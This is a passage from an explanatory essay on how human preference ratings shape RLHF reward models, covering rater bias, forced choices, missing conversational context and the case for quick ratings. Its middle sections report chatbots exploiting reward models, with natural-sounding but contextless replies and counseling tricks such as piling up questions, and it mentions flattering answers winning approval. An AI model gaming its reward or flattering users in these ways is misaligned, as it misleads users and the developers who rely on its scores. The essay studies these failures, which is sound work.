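Part of that gap may come from the scale itself. Someone who rates every dangerous request between 90 and 100 can't be very inconsistent, so strict raters tend to look consistent even if they pay little attention. The 18.6% shows that the choice of raters matters, but it doesn't show which verdicts were right. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

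Labelers often report having no preference when given the option. In a study by He and colleagues, labelers answered "neutral" for 31% of helpfulness judgments and 44% of harmfulness judgments. The *JudgmentBench* instructions require people to choose even if it feels like a coin toss. Forced choices do little damage if people pick at random, because the reward model will learn to give the two answers similar scores. They do more damage if people break ties by picking the longer or better-formatted answer, because the reward model will learn to favor length or formatting.

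A labeler's preferences may also depend on how they feel. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could change which answers labelers prefer. Some labelers may move between rating chatbots and reviewing disturbing material for the same employer. If strain made them prefer immediate reassurance to measured advice, the reward model would learn that preference.

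Averaging over many labelers wouldn't necessarily remove the bias from strain. Suppose rested labelers choose the reassuring answer 40% of the time and strained labelers choose it 70% of the time. If half the labels come from strained labelers, the reassuring answer wins 55% of comparisons, so the reward model will score it higher even though rested labelers prefer the other answer.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it but no measurements of labelers' stress. Ambady and Gray found that sad people judged teachers less accurately, which gives some support to the idea that mood affects brief judgments. Their experiment is far from showing that labelers' moods measurably change a chatbot.

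### Reward models that ignore the conversation

A reward model can also be given too little context. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) wanted to make a companion chatbot sound more human, so they trained reward models to tell human messages from machine-written ones. One version was given only the message, and the other was also given the conversation before it.

The version without context was right on 91% of ordinary messages and 91% of a harder set from chatbots that had learned to fool earlier judges. The version with context scored 89% and 31%. But a chatbot trained against the version without context learned to produce natural-sounding messages that ignored the logic of the conversation. The version with context gave a better balance, and the researchers considered it the only usable one.

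"Ha, same here, what a day" sounds human, but it's a terrible reply to someone whose father has just died. A reward based on isolated messages would miss this, however accurate it was about them. The result shows that missing context can ruin a reward that looks accurate. It isn't direct evidence about hasty labelers, because the labels recorded who wrote each message, not what people thought of it.

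Adding the context does not always stop a chatbot from exploiting the reward model. In *Evolving Penalties*, the counseling study, a chatbot continued its own conversations with simulated users, and the reward model saw everything up to each reply. The chatbot still used some of the tricks it had learned from single replies, such as asking several questions at once or offering a list of options.

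This may be partly because the reward for a conversation was the average score of its replies, so it did not directly measure whether the conversation as a whole had helped. A counselor who asks three thoughtful questions in every reply could score well each time without ever helping. Summing rewards over short robot clips has the same weakness when the result depends on how the parts fit together.

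### Where quick ratings work

Quick ratings also have advantages. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that labelers preferred answers from a model trained with human feedback to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. That comparison also relied on labelers' approval, but the trained models did better on a test of truthfulness too. On simple requests, the answer often contains everything a labeler needs to judge it. A labeler can see within seconds that a chatbot has answered in the wrong language or ignored half the question.

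After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI still described thumbs ratings as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since people may give it for a correct answer or a flattering one. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

Faster judgments also let developers collect far more ratings. He and colleagues found that people took nearly five minutes to explain a judgment afterward, about five times as long as they took to make it. Suppose a labeler is right 65% of the time after one minute and 80% after seven minutes. If labelers' mistakes are independent, the majority of seven one-minute labelers is also right 80% of the time, for the same total labeler time. In about the time one labeler spends on a 20-minute evaluation, a developer could collect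 21 one-minute ratings, and the majority would be right 92% of the time.

The advantage of using many labelers disappears if most of them make the same mistake. Invented evidence that convinces one hurried reader will probably convince many others, and even a hundred people who rate a reassuring answer immediately will do so before the outcome is known. Slower checking is worthwhile for long documents, complicated programs and arguments that depend on sources. For advice about money, work or relationships, it would make more sense to ask some users to rate the answer again after they have acted on it.
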